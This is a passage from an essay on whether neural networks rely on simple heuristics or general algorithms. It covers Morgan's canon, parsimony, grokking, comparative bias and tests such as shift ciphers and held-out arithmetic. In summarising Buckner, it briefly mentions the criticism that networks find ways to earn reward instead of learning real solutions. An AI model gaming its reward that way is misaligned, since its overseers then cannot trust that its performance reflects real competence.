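Morgan's canon is the principle that animals should not be credited with more complex mental processes than their behaviour requires. Geirhos and colleagues adapted it for networks, where it would make the simplest rule the default explanation. A good reason to apply such a principle to networks is that people tend to assume a network that recognises objects as well as they do also uses shape as they do, which The Gradient's *Shortcuts* calls the "same strategy assumption". Under the canon, they would need evidence that the network uses shape.

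According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Morgan's Canon*, most readers today treat the canon as a principle of parsimony. But in the historical account that the entry reports, Morgan came to defend it by arguing that evolution could produce very different minds in different species, so people shouldn't assume that an animal's mind works like their own. This argument also applies well to neural networks, whose origins differ from ours far more than an animal's do. However, it gives no reason to expect a network's method to be simple, only a reason not to assume that it is human-like.

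Another difficulty for the parsimony version is deciding what counts as simple. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, grant that the most parsimonious view of language models is that they rely on shallow patterns and understand nothing. But they then describe "grokking", which this view struggles to explain. A small network first memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. Much later in training, it starts to get the new ones right, usually while its internal complexity falls. When it does, the general method is more compact than the memorised examples. Similarly, an account of arithmetic that lists thousands of neurons, each covering some sums, is not obviously simpler than one that describes a single procedure for adding.

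Parsimony can favour either side, depending on whether one measures the sophistication of the method or the length of its full description. Both measures favour a single rule such as word overlap, but they may not both favour a large bag of heuristics.

The philosopher Buckner raises an objection about fairness in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, which responds to four common criticisms of neural networks, including that they find ways to earn reward instead of learning real solutions. He argues that these criticisms involve a comparative bias, a tendency to hold machines to a standard that people might not meet either. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* also questions whether comparisons between natural and artificial intelligence are fair at all, since even animal species differ in their senses, motives and bodies.

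Hoffman's psychologist illustrates Buckner's point. A weighted sum predicted his ratings better than a model based on his own account of how he made them. Anyone who applies the canon strictly to networks should also say that this psychologist merely added up scores, and few people would accept that on the basis of one correlation. Human judges also show some of the biases that researchers criticise in model judges, such as a preference for longer answers. But a consistent standard could equally lead us to credit people with less reasoning, and showing that humans use shortcuts is not evidence that a particular network avoids them.

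A failed test is weak evidence if the test doesn't suit the subject. Cherep and colleagues draw this lesson from research on animals, where an apparent lack of intelligence has sometimes been due to the experimenter's methods. Test design can also affect a language model's score, as with the chat models that did worse on HANS when their prompts included three examples.

The default matters most when the evidence doesn't favor either explanation. If a simple rule and a sophisticated method predict the same answer, observing that answer leaves the odds between them unchanged. This is usually the case on ordinary inputs, so anyone who applies the canon there is relying on a prior belief that networks tend to learn simple rules. That belief would have led to the right conclusion about BERT on HANS, but not about GPT-4 on the lexical overlap cases or the ten models that Li and colleagues compared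 on CORE-100.

The canon is easier to defend as advice about what to test first. A one-cue rule takes little effort to test, and it makes definite predictions that can fail. But a researcher who says that a network only uses word overlap is also making a claim about its internals, and needs as much evidence as one who says that the network understands grammar.

### Whether heuristics and algorithms are opposites

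People in this debate often assume that a network either follows heuristics or has learned a real algorithm, a procedure that works for every input of the task. Some interpretability researchers have proposed that a network consists entirely of heuristics. In one version of this hypothesis, each layer contains many heuristics, and later layers use their outputs. A heuristic here is a simple, understandable function learned from the training data, such as looking up a value or checking whether two conditions hold.

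Critics replied that this definition excludes almost nothing. One can break any computation into steps small enough to be simple, so the hypothesis fits every possible network. A network made of simple parts could also still be hard to understand, just as a computer with billions of logic gates is hard to understand even though each gate is simple.

The researcher who proposed this version agreed that it "explains too much" as it stands, and defended the narrower claim that people will be able to understand the heuristics and how they combine, at least for one input at a time. This claim could turn out to be false. A critic pointed out that it doesn't follow from the definition, and suggested making the hypothesis more precise, for instance by requiring each heuristic to depend on fewer than five others in earlier layers. The proposer preferred to leave out such limits until there was more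 evidence, but without them it is hard to say what finding would count against the hypothesis.

The two sides also disagreed about an experiment with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along in the alphabet. GPT-4 was unusually good at decoding shifts of 13, by far the most common kind online, which suggests it had memorised patterns. But it was also better at small shifts than at large ones, even though a shift of one is much rarer than a shift of 13. A model that moved each letter one place at a time, with some chance of error at each step, would do worse on larger shifts. Critics of the hypothesis therefore took the better performance on small shifts as evidence of an algorithm. Its defender answered that the model could have one heuristic for turning "b" into "a", another for turning "c" into "b", and so on, with a limited ability to chain them.

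These two accounts are largely compatible. Each one-place shift can be called a heuristic, and the shifts applied repeatedly form an algorithm for decoding the cipher, though an unreliable one if the chain sometimes breaks.

Beckmann and Queloz take a compatible view, arguing that a single model can contain memorised text, shallow heuristics and compact general circuits, and that the useful question is which of these it relies on for a given task. The models that tracked shuffled objects partly by parity are a small example of this mix, since they appeared to combine that easily computed cue with a more general procedure.

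Researchers can still test whether a network has a single general procedure for a task or only a bag of heuristics. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 doesn't help with a sum that equals 400, but a procedure for adding and carrying works for results of either size. Researchers could train a small network on sums, leaving out all those with results in a certain range, and then test it on the missing sums. The network should do badly on them if it relies on a bag of heuristics with no neurons for that range, but not if it has learned to carry.
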